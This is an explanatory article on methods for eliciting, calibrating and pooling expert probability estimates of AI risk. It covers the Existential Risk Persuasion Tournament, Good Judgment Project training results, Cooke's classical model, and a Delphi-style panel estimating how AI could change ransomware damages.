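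The XPT was closer to the second case. When its 88 superforecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of zero. Two of the 29 AI experts gave extremely low answers, and the other experts' answers were spread fairly evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between about 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The experts' well-known median of 3% was therefore roughly the middle of a very wide range, and their answers did not cluster around it.

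The highest and lowest answers come from only two people, so the range between them can exaggerate disagreement. The range of the middle half of answers is less sensitive to outliers, but in the XPT it also tended to cover at least one order of magnitude, and sometimes several. The 15 specialists in general existential risk agreed more than any other group on extinction by 2100, but even their answers differed by one or two orders of magnitude.

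Estimates varied more for the near future. The AI experts' probabilities of extinction by 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude, and the gap between the groups' medians was also larger for earlier dates.

| AI causes human extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
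| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The two groups look closest in the figures for 2100, which people quote most often. This is probably partly because answers about 2100 were higher, and probabilities have less room to differ in relative terms as they approach 100%.

A confidence interval around a median can be misleading for a similar reason. It shows how much the median might change if the researchers surveyed a different sample of the same kind of people, and it narrows as the sample grows. A survey of 10,000 experts could estimate the median very precisely, at 3%, even if most of them thought the risk was below 0.1% or above 30%. An analyst should also report the spread, such as the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles.

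### Bias, information and noise in forecasting tournaments

Some variation between forecasts is useful because it reflects information about the outcome. Satopää and colleagues give the example of a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice and asks for the probability of two heads. A forecaster with no further information should say 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails, so over repeated rounds her forecasts vary with the outcome.

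If the researcher instead shows her an unrelated toss and she mistakes it for the first one, her answers vary just as much, but the variation is noise because it is unrelated to the outcome. If she sees neither toss and believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 36% in every round, which is bias.

Satopää and colleagues built these distinctions into a statistical model. An event happens if Z\*, the unobserved sum of everything that affects the event, is above zero. Each forecaster bases her probability on Z, her own reading of the evidence. Bias is the average of Z minus the average of Z\*. Information is the covariance of Z and Z\*, a measure of how closely they move together. Noise is the variance of Z minus that covariance.

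They fitted the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, made 30 days before each question closed. The questions asked whether some change in world politics would happen, and stayed open for at most 180 days. The project had randomly assigned people to receive training in probabilistic reasoning or not, and to work in teams or alone. Each year it also put its top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, into elite teams. The table shows how much of the comparison group's Brier score each change removed through each route.

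| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training people who work in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Elite teams instead of ordinary trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction contributed the most in every row. This was surprising for training, which the project had designed to correct biases such as ignoring how often similar events happen. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training helped people translate vague hunches into numbers more consistently. Teamwork was the only change that clearly reduced bias, perhaps because the project had warned teams against conformity and told members to question each other.

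Removing all noise would cut a typical comparison group's Brier score by about half, according to the model's estimates. Removing all bias and supplying all the missing information would each cut it by roughly a quarter.

These proportions may not apply to AI risk. In the same data, reducing bias mattered more at longer horizons within the 60 days studied, so bias may matter far more for a question about 2100. The noise term also includes any variation the model fails to explain, so some of it could be a systematic effect that the researchers left out, although their checks on simulated data make this less likely. The last row is also weaker evidence because the project chose superforecasters for their good scores, and people with very noisy forecasts were unlikely to qualify.

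Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, used the same model to study pooling. Averaging the probabilities of untrained people who worked alone improved their Brier score by about 0.05 overall. Reducing noise improved the score by about 0.07, but increased bias and lost information made it about 0.02 worse.

The extra bias comes from the limits of the probability scale. Noise can raise a forecast of 2% a lot but lower it by only two points, so an average of noisy forecasts is often too close to 50%. Dropping the most extreme answers before averaging removed much of this bias, and averaging on an unlimited scale similar to log-odds removed almost all of it. Either method would probably help when estimating small AI risks, where a few noisy high answers can dominate the mean. Increasing the crowd from 5 to 75 people improved these averages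 only slightly.

### Extremizing

An average can also be too cautious. Suppose five people each start out giving an event a 50% chance, and each then finds an independent piece of evidence that raises her estimate to 70%. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 70%. But each piece multiplied the odds by 7/3, so someone with all five should have odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%. If the five people had all relied on the same evidence, 70% would be correct.

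Extremizing means moving a pooled forecast further from 50% to try to recover the missing confidence. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a number *k*. The forecast moves away from 50% if *k* is above 1 and towards 50% if *k* is below 1. In the example, *k* should be 5 if the evidence is entirely separate and 1 if it is entirely shared.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, report that extremizing was part of the Good Judgment Project's most successful pooling rule, which was up to 60% more accurate than the simple mean of forecasts in a control group. The rule also discounted old forecasts and gave more weight to people who had better records or put in more effort, so extremizing can't account for all of the improvement.

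The project could estimate *k* because it had hundreds of questions with known answers. Nobody can do this for human extinction, and the choice of *k* has a large effect on the pooled estimate. For the five experts whose geometric mean of odds is 3.1%, a *k* of 1.5 gives 0.6%, while a *k* of 0.5 gives 15%.

Moving a forecast about extinction away from 50% may also not be right. Satopää and colleagues tested a more elaborate rule that moves the pooled forecast away from the probability the forecasters would share before adding their own evidence. They used 50% because the project had not asked people for that probability. AI experts might instead start from about 0.1%, reasoning that new technologies hardly ever threaten everyone. An average of 3.1% would then mean that their evidence had raised their estimate of the risk, and extremizing should raise it further. With a *k* of 1.5, the result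 is about 15%, compared with 0.6% if they start from 50%.

The elaborate rule worked best overall for people who had worked alone. It did worse than averaging on the unlimited scale for crowds almost entirely of teammates, because teammates had already shared their evidence and their remaining differences were mostly noise. XPT participants also exchanged arguments in teams, so there is little reason to extremize their pooled forecasts strongly.

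### When disagreement is information

All the averages described here treat disagreement as noise, but an expert who differs from the rest may know something they don't. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a serious incident at 5%, and a tenth, who has seen an unpublished test of the AI system, puts it at 60%. The median is 5%, and the geometric mean of odds is about 7%. Asking the tenth expert about the test and letting the others reconsider would be much better.

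Experts may also have the same facts but different models of the world. Suppose two experts agree that the risk of a catastrophe is 1% if AI progresses slowly and 20% if it progresses rapidly. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 80%, so their overall estimates are 2.9% and 16.2%. The mean, about 9.6%, doesn't show that they disagree only about the speed of progress. An analyst who asked separately about the speed of progress and the risk at each speed would discover this, and could tell a government what to monitor. As evidence about the speed of progress arrived, the experts' estimates should converge.

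Very wide disagreement is a sign that somebody's forecasts contain errors. If one forecaster gave each of 1,000 events a 50% chance and another gave each a one-in-a-million chance, they could not both be well calibrated.

The XPT provides some evidence about which explanation applies to AI. Participants received background material, explained their reasoning and could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. If they had disagreed mainly because some knew facts that others didn't, discussion should have brought their estimates closer together. Different models of the world and noise in estimates of small probabilities are both more plausible explanations. Participants may also have read each other's arguments carelessly.

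Satopää and colleagues' model counts variation as information only to the extent that it correlates with outcomes, so researchers could apply their method to short-term AI questions but not to extinction. For extinction, an analyst can ask the experts again a few weeks later. If an expert changes her answer but can't point to new evidence or a new argument, the change is probably noise, and the analyst can safely average it away. If two experts give the same answers as before, and those answers differ by a factor of 1,000, the analyst should find out which assumptions explain the difference and publish an estimate for each set of assumptions alongside the pooled figure.

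## Testing and training experts for calibration

Asking the same experts again shows how noisy their answers are, but not how accurate they are. To measure accuracy, an analyst has to test the experts on questions with known answers. She can then show them their results to help them learn to state probabilities better, or she can give more weight to the experts who did best.

Training and performance weighting don't replace asking for comparisons, because the three methods change different parts of the process. Reference lotteries and ratio questions change what experts have to answer. Training prepares experts to answer ordinary questions about probability, and performance weighting changes only how much each answer counts in the pooled estimate. Researchers could use all three, for example by training a panel, asking for ratios and then weighting the results.

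### A calibration exercise

In a common version of the exercise, an expert answers many questions with two possible answers, such as which of two AI models came out first. For each one, she also says how confident she is, from 50% for a pure guess to 100%. The analyst groups the answers by confidence and counts how many were right. Suppose one expert gets these results on 100 questions:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right | Accuracy |
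|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 70% | 30 | 19 | 63% |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

Her average confidence was 73%, but she was right only 65% of the time, so she was overconfident by eight percentage points. On a graph of accuracy against confidence, a perfectly calibrated person's results would lie on the diagonal. Hers start on the diagonal and fall below it as her confidence rises. When she feels 90% sure, she should apparently say about 75%. Doing so would have lowered her Brier score on those 20 questions from 0.21 to about 0.19.

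The expert then answers a new set of questions to see whether the correction works. She needs many questions because results from a small set are noisy. Even a perfectly calibrated person who is 90% confident in each of 20 answers would get 15 or fewer right about 4% of the time.

The exercise also works for quantities. If the expert gives 20 ranges and is 90% sure that each contains the true value, about 18 of them should. If only 12 do, her ranges are too narrow.

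Good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, give the example of a city where it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. She lacks *resolution*, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. Feedback about overconfidence can correct how an expert uses the probability scale, but it can't supply facts the expert doesn't know.

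Early experiments with calibration training were intensive. In 1980, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 45 minutes of instruction and then 22 one-hour test sessions. A later study by Stone and Opel used six two-hour sessions. According to Moore and colleagues, people became better calibrated, but the benefit faded and carried over only partly to other kinds of questions.

### The Good Judgment Project's training experiments

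The Good Judgment Project tested a much shorter course on far more realistic questions. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, then asked them to forecast world events for about nine months. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for all four years, from 2011 to 2015.

In the first year, the project tried two online modules of about 45 minutes each. The probability module taught people to look for comparison classes and base rates, average several estimates, use statistical models where possible and watch for common errors such as overconfidence. The scenario module taught them to imagine best and worst cases, question their assumptions and make sure their probabilities added up to 100%. The project merged the modules in the second year. In the third, it added more graphics and quizzes, and advice on political reasoning,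 such as identifying the most powerful people involved and what they want. The course never took more than an hour.

The project used the original Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. For a yes-or-no question this is twice the score defined earlier, so it runs from 0 to 2, and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The table covers people who worked alone.

| Year | Group | People | Average Brier score | Improvement |
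|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No training | 152 | 0.42 | |
| 1 | Probability training | 119 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1 | Scenario training | 113 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | No training | 194 | 0.39 | |
| 2 | Training | 205 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | No training | 116 | 0.34 | |
| 3 | Training | 97 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | No training | 131 | 0.38 | |
| 4 | Training | 102 | 0.35 | 7% |

An improvement of 6% to 12% is modest, but good for an hour of training. Its exact size is less certain than it appears in the table, because Chang and colleagues included only people who attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If the first-year groups started out about equal in size, fewer trained than untrained people reached that threshold, and the trained people who did may have been unusually keen. This can't explain the whole effect, because Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical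 Forecasting Tournament*, also found that training helped when they analysed almost everyone assigned to a group in the first year, including people in teams.

Returning forecasters stayed in the same group, so in later years some trained forecasters had taken the course more than once. Trained newcomers did 10%, 3% and 7% better than untrained newcomers in the second, third and fourth years. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, partly because the groups were small. An AI expert who takes such a course once would probably get a benefit towards the lower end of the range. Experience without training didn't help, and in the third year untrained veterans did 9% worse than untrained newcomers.

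Part of the benefit of training seems to have come from forecasting more often. In the third year, trained people made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question, while untrained people made 1.9. Frequent updates improve scores because news arrives while a question is open. Most AI risk surveys ask for an answer only once, so training could help their participants less.

In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which lessons they had used. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes were more accurate than the rest. This is consistent with comparison classes improving accuracy, but forecasters may also have used them mainly on questions where a good comparison was easy to find.

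Moore and colleagues examined calibration separately, using 494,552 forecasts from the first three years. They compared forecasters' confidence in the outcomes each forecaster thought most likely with how often those outcomes occurred.

| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
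| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Training more than halved overconfidence, mainly by making people less confident. It barely increased how often they were right. This fits the earlier finding that training mostly removes noise, since noise makes forecasts look overconfident by pushing some of them too close to 0% or 100%.

People who rated themselves as more expert on a question were not noticeably more accurate or better calibrated. Knowing a subject well is therefore not a good reason to excuse specialists from a calibration exercise. However, most participants were educated volunteers, so the experiments don't show how much specialists would gain.

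### Are good forecasters good at everything?

An analyst who can't test experts' accuracy on the question she cares about might test a related skill instead. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, checked whether superforecasters were also better at three such skills than undergraduates and regular forecasters, who had worked alone without training. The first of two surveys had 173 superforecasters, 75 regular forecasters and 92 undergraduates, and the second had 67, 90 and 186, respectively.

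To measure consistency and discrimination, the researchers asked people to put numbers on the probability phrases in sentences such as "It is likely that China will seize control of Second Thomas Shoal". A consistent person gives a phrase a narrow range of meanings and doesn't change them much from one event to another. A discriminating person puts "almost certain" and "almost impossible" far apart. To measure coherence, the second survey used problems that require combining a base rate with new evidence. In one, 10 out of 1,000 people have HIV and all 10 test positive, but so do 40 of the people without it. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 10 in 50, or 20%, chance of having HIV.

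| Problem | Superforecasters correct | Regular forecasters correct | Undergraduates correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV test | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Cookie jars | 55% | 28% | 28% |
| Cracked engine part | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Breast cancer screening | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Die and urns | 34% | 13% | 5% |

Superforecasters did best on every problem, though fewer than half solved three of the five. Those who got a problem wrong generally missed by about as much as other people. Superforecasters also distinguished more sharply between phrases and usually gave them narrower ranges, but the event described influenced their answers as much as anyone else's. In the second survey, their range for "almost impossible" still averaged 15 percentage points, easily wide enough to include both the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 (0.38%) and the experts' (3%).

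Superforecasters had also received training and worked in elite teams, so the comparison can't show whether they had these skills beforehand. Across all participants, the correlations between the three skills were only 0.08 to 0.39. A coherence test may help identify good forecasters in a large group, but it is a poor guide to any one person's accuracy.

The same paper repeats a claim that superforecasters were about 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls this a common misconception. The original study tested the Good Judgment Project's best method of pooling forecasts, so some of the advantage may have come from the pooling rather than from the forecasters themselves.

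### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's *classical model*, which he set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), weights experts by how well they do on a test. The test is a set of seed questions, often about ten, which the experts answer along with the study's main questions. Each seed question is about a quantity in the experts' field whose true value the analyst knows, or will soon learn, but the experts do not. For AI, the quantity could be an unreleased model's score on a test, or the time skilled people took to finish an unpublished task.

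For each quantity, the expert gives a value she thinks has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value with a 50% chance, and a value with a 95% chance. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If she is well calibrated, the true values should fall into the bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s be the shares that actually do so over N seed questions. The mismatch is

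I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ),

and the calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it by comparing 2N × I(s, p) with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score, K, is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst chooses a background range that covers all the experts' answers and calculates Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), where rᵢ is the fraction of that range in bin i. K is the average of this sum over all the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to C × K if C is above a cutoff, and is zero otherwise.

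Suppose three experts answer 20 seed questions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every background range runs from 0 to 100 and that each expert's ranges are all the same width.

| Expert | Typical 5%, 50% and 95% values | True values in each bin | C | K | C × K | Weight with a cutoff of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 40% |
| B | 30, 50, 70 | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 60% |
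| C | 40, 50, 60 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 0.007 | 0 |

Expert A is perfectly calibrated, but B gets more weight because B's ranges are narrower and still reasonably well calibrated. C's ranges are narrower still, but eight of the 20 true values fell outside them, when only two should have. Calibration scores can fall almost to zero, while information scores change slowly, so an expert can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

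The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions using these weights. If the experts put the chance that an attack causes more than $10 billion in damage at 10%, 4% and 0.1%, the weighted estimate is 6.4%, compared with 4.7% under equal weights.

The calibration score also depends on the number of questions. If C had answered only ten questions, with 2, 3, 3 and 2 true values in the four bins, the shares would be the same, but the score would be 0.10 and C would have passed the cutoff. With few seed questions, an analyst can't reliably tell overconfidence from bad luck.

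### Do the weights work on new questions?

An analyst can choose the cutoff that gives the pooled answer the best score on the seed questions. If she then compares performance weighting with equal weighting on those same questions, performance weighting has an unfair advantage, so a fair test needs questions that had no influence on the weights. In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) found that performance weighting beat equal weighting in all but one of 33 professional studies when they scored both on the questions used to set the weights.

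The true answers to a study's main questions are rarely available, so researchers test the weighting on seed questions they have held back. Robert Clemen did this in 2008 by removing one seed question at a time, calculating the weights from the rest and forecasting the missing answer. Performance weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 21% of the time.

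Cooke replied that Clemen's test was biased against performance weighting. When the analyst removes a question that an expert got badly wrong, her calibration score on the remaining questions usually goes up, so she gets extra weight on the question she got wrong. Removing larger groups of questions reduces this problem but leaves fewer questions for calculating the weights.

Colson and Cooke split each study's seed questions into a training set and a test set in every possible way. Performance weighting lost some calibration on the test questions, but its pooled distributions were more informative, and it scored higher overall in most of the studies when the training set was large. This is decent evidence that differences between experts persist across similar questions. However, Cooke developed the method, and the comparison used the same score, calibration multiplied by information, that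 the method uses to set its weights.

For AI risk, the hardest part is finding suitable seed questions. Experts who estimate worm damage well may be poor at estimating how fast AI will improve, and no question with a known answer closely resembles one about human extinction. With a general test of skill, researchers would not have to write new seed questions for each study. According to the blog post *the forecasting proficiency test*, Mark Himmelstein led a Forecasting Research Institute project that developed a short test that predicts over 60% of the variation in people's forecasting performance in other settings. Nobody can yet check whether it also predicts how accurate people's forecasts about 2100 will be.

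### How XPT participants did on AI progress

The XPT provides a natural set of seed questions for AI risk, because the same people forecast both near-term developments and extinction. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute reported on the forecasters' accuracy, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of these concerned AI results that surprised most participants: performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

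| Result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A low probability for something that happens isn't necessarily a mistake, but both groups underestimated progress in all four cases, the superforecasters by more. The four results were far from independent, because they all resulted from the same general improvement in language models. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. If the results count as only one piece of evidence, the ratio is closer to 3 to 1.

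The experts did worse on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Experts in both fields predicted faster progress than superforecasters did, which was right for AI and wrong for climate technology. The AI experts may therefore have done better partly because of a general optimism about technology in their own field.

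Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Weights based on the AI questions would favour the experts, weights based on these climate questions would favour the superforecasters, and weights based on every question would treat the groups about equally. The choice of seed questions would therefore matter more than the weighting formula. Better weights still might not change the estimate of extinction risk much, because accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to participants' beliefs about long-term risks.

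Individual participants easily beat members of the public, but not two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There were weak signs that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule.

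### Rare events

A forecaster who always predicts that nothing will change does well on most tests but would miss any catastrophe, so short-run tests can reward the wrong habit. The Good Judgment Project's questions avoided this problem because their sponsor rejected events that seemed to have less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. As a result, forecasters were scored mainly on events between those limits, while most estimates of extinction from AI are below 10%.

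Forecasters were least reliable when they did use the ends of the scale. Moore and colleagues found that 7.8% of forecasts expressed complete certainty, but only 84% of these came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true 90% of the time. This drop in accuracy at the top of the scale appeared in both trained and untrained groups, so an hour of training did not eliminate it.

Testing small probabilities directly takes an enormous number of questions. Suppose 1,000 independent events each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. One forecaster correctly says 1 in 1,000 every time, and another says 1 in 100,000. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score.

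If exactly one of the events happens, the forecasters' totals on the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score are almost the same, at 0.999 and 1.000. Their totals on the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, are much further apart, at 7.9 and 11.5. Lower is better on both scores. An analyst who wants to test judgments of rare events should therefore use the logarithmic score, or at least report it. Because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, the analyst should warn participants before they start.

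### Distant events

Forecasts are less accurate when the event is further away. In the second year of the Good Judgment Project, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues compared forecasts made in the first and last weeks of questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| People working alone | First week | Last week |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Probability training | 0.42 | 0.24 |

Training improved the score by 0.04 in the first week, but waiting until the last week improved it by about 0.2. Someone asked about AI in 2100 can't wait for the news that makes late forecasts accurate, so her position is much closer to that of the first-week forecasters. Their average scores were only slightly better than the 0.5 they would have got on yes-or-no questions by always saying 50%.

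Forecasting skill still matters at longer range. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) cites a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. About 70% of superforecasters also kept their status from one year to the next, so luck can't explain most of their success. But Kokotajlo notes that geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years ahead and much harder to predict at five, ten or twenty. He concludes that the project's results are not direct evidence about predicting distant AI events, though he expects the good forecasting habits it identified, such as starting from comparison classes, to be useful there too.

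Test questions with long horizons can take years to score. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had horizons from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that only 69 had a clear answer by June 2023. A panel that waited for the rest before setting its experts' weights would be relying on forecasts made when AI systems were very different.

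A few forecasts are old enough to test over decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), scored judgments that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster for border changes as forecasts looked further ahead. Expertise can therefore improve forecasts decades ahead on some subjects, but a good record on one subject doesn't show that expertise will help on another. Forecasters of nuclear proliferation in 1988 could also study several countries that had built weapons and others that had tried, whereas forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no past cases to study.

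## Structured group protocols in AI risk studies

When no test can show which experts to trust, researchers can still ask them to explain their estimates, learn from one another and answer again. Ordinary meetings are a poor way to do this because people tend to go along with the majority or with whoever has the highest status. A structured protocol sets rules for when experts answer alone, what they see of other people's answers, and when they may change their own.

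### Delphi and IDEA

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing, makes estimates alone and writes down the reasons for them. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, including the reasons behind unusually high and low ones. The experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. Three rounds typically take three to four months, as Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi*.

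The summary can reveal that two experts read a question differently, or that one of them knows something the others don't. But it also shows everyone the majority view. If the answers then converge, the experts may have learned something, or they may just dislike standing out.

IDEA, a modified form of Delphi, takes its name from its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the evidence and make private estimates. They then compare these estimates and discuss why they differ. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and the analyst pools the results. For every quantity, the analyst asks four questions:

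1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

Experts are often overconfident when asked for a 95% range. Letting them choose a range first and then say how sure they are of it is supposed to reduce this.

Suppose an expert's best guess for the average ransom in a type of cyberattack is $600,000, and she is 60% confident that it falls between $500,000 and $900,000. A colleague gives the same range but is 90% confident. To compare their answers, the analyst can stretch her range to 90% confidence by multiplying each side's distance from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5. Her range becomes $450,000 to $1.05 million. This rule can produce impossible values, such as a probability above 100%, so some researchers fit a bounded probability distribution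 to the answers instead.

### From a hacking puzzle to a ransom payment

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published nine models of how AI could change the annual cost of cyberattacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the probability of success and the damage per success. A panel of human experts used IDEA for only one of the nine, which covers ransomware attacks on businesses with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers in this model are criminal groups of about ten people, with roughly $1 million to spend, who steal and encrypt a company's data and then demand payment.

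The size of the ransom is one part of the damage. The experts' worksheet gave a baseline for attackers without useful AI, in which 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The experts then estimated the average payment for attackers with AI at five levels of ability. The researchers described each level by the hardest puzzle the AI could solve from Cybench, a collection of hacking competition problems. For example, the experts estimated the average payment if the hardest puzzle the AI could solve was Randsubware.

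| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Difficulty rank out of 42 | Median estimate of the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 3 | $550,000 |
| Primary Knowledge | 11 | $550,000 |
| Partial Tenacity | 24 | $578,000 |
| Shuffled AES | 34 | $632,000 |
| Randsubware | 38 | $750,000 |

Lorenz and Fritz report these as the nine experts' first-round medians. At the highest level, the payment is 36% above the baseline. If 30% of victims still pay, the expected ransom per successful attack rises from $165,000 to $225,000.

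The experts thought AI would have a larger effect on the number of attacks. For the highest level of ability, their second-round medians were 30 criminal groups instead of 10, and 400 attempts per group each year instead of 200. Together with the larger payments, these increases would raise total ransom payments roughly eightfold, even if AI did not make any single attack more likely to succeed.

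### Why use a puzzle?

The puzzle gives experts a shared reference, like the die or the urn in a comparison of probabilities. If the analyst asked about "a much more capable AI", each expert would imagine a different system, whereas a puzzle sets one level of ability that other people can test. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, count an AI as able to solve a puzzle if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. They also assume that it can solve the easier puzzles and usually fails on harder ones.

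This lets an analyst reuse the experts' answers when a company releases a new model, by testing the model on the puzzles and looking up the corresponding estimates. But the experts still have to judge what else an AI that can solve Randsubware could do. No experiment connects skill at this puzzle to the size of a ransom, so they have to reason by analogy, and the analogy is loose for any part of an attack that relies on deceiving or pressuring people.

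Real models also don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues used a second benchmark, BountyBench, which contains real software vulnerabilities, and ranked 47 of its tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI agent they knew of had solved those ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. They added these ranks to get 113, then counted how many ranks, starting from 1, they could add without exceeding that total. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved two of those and three much harder ones. Their estimates for "current" AI, meaning AI as of October 2025, depend on this conversion.

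### What the work demanded of the experts

The ransomware model has ten quantities that could change with AI, and the experts considered five levels of AI ability for each. That makes 50 estimates per round, each with four numbers and a written reason, or 400 numbers over two rounds. Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. Murray and colleagues say in their methodology paper that one model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. To save effort, they don't ask how AI would change a probability whose baseline is above 85%. The panel still left 13% of the spaces for written reasons blank.

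Some answers suggest that the task was too demanding. One expert gave an estimate only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking it into account. Another gave the same estimate for all five levels of ability, perhaps because of fatigue or perhaps because they believed that AI made no difference to that quantity.

The researchers also checked whether each expert gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the panel's average. The correlations between range width and distance from the average ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts therefore tended to be less certain when they disagreed with the group, while others were about equally certain either way. The correlations don't show who was right, because the whole group could have been wrong.

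Between the two rounds, superforecasters led an online workshop where the experts discussed their estimates. When they discussed the number of attackers, some argued that the main barrier to joining the ransomware business is getting a reputation and a place in an established criminal network, rather than technical skill. One network, LockBit, had asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought new groups could work alone with old, publicly available ransomware, especially in countries with weak law enforcement. The discussion showed that the experts disagreed about what limits the number of attackers, and an expert's view on that matters more to her estimate than her view of AI's hacking skill.

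The spread of the panel's answers then fell by about a quarter, from 0.73 to 0.55 by Lorenz and Fritz's measure. But fewer than 1% of the experts' written reasons mentioned the panel's average or feedback, so it is hard to tell whether the arguments persuaded them or they simply moved towards the group.

All these estimates start from a baseline that the researchers supplied, so an error in the baseline could affect the whole panel. To test whether a reviewer would notice such an error, the researchers changed three of the 12 baseline probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, but the test involved only one expert, and the planted errors may have been easier to spot than honest mistakes.

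### When a language model fills in the rest

A human panel for each of the other eight models would have taken too long, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. On the ransomware model, which also had a human panel, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. The results for the other eight models may therefore be too low.

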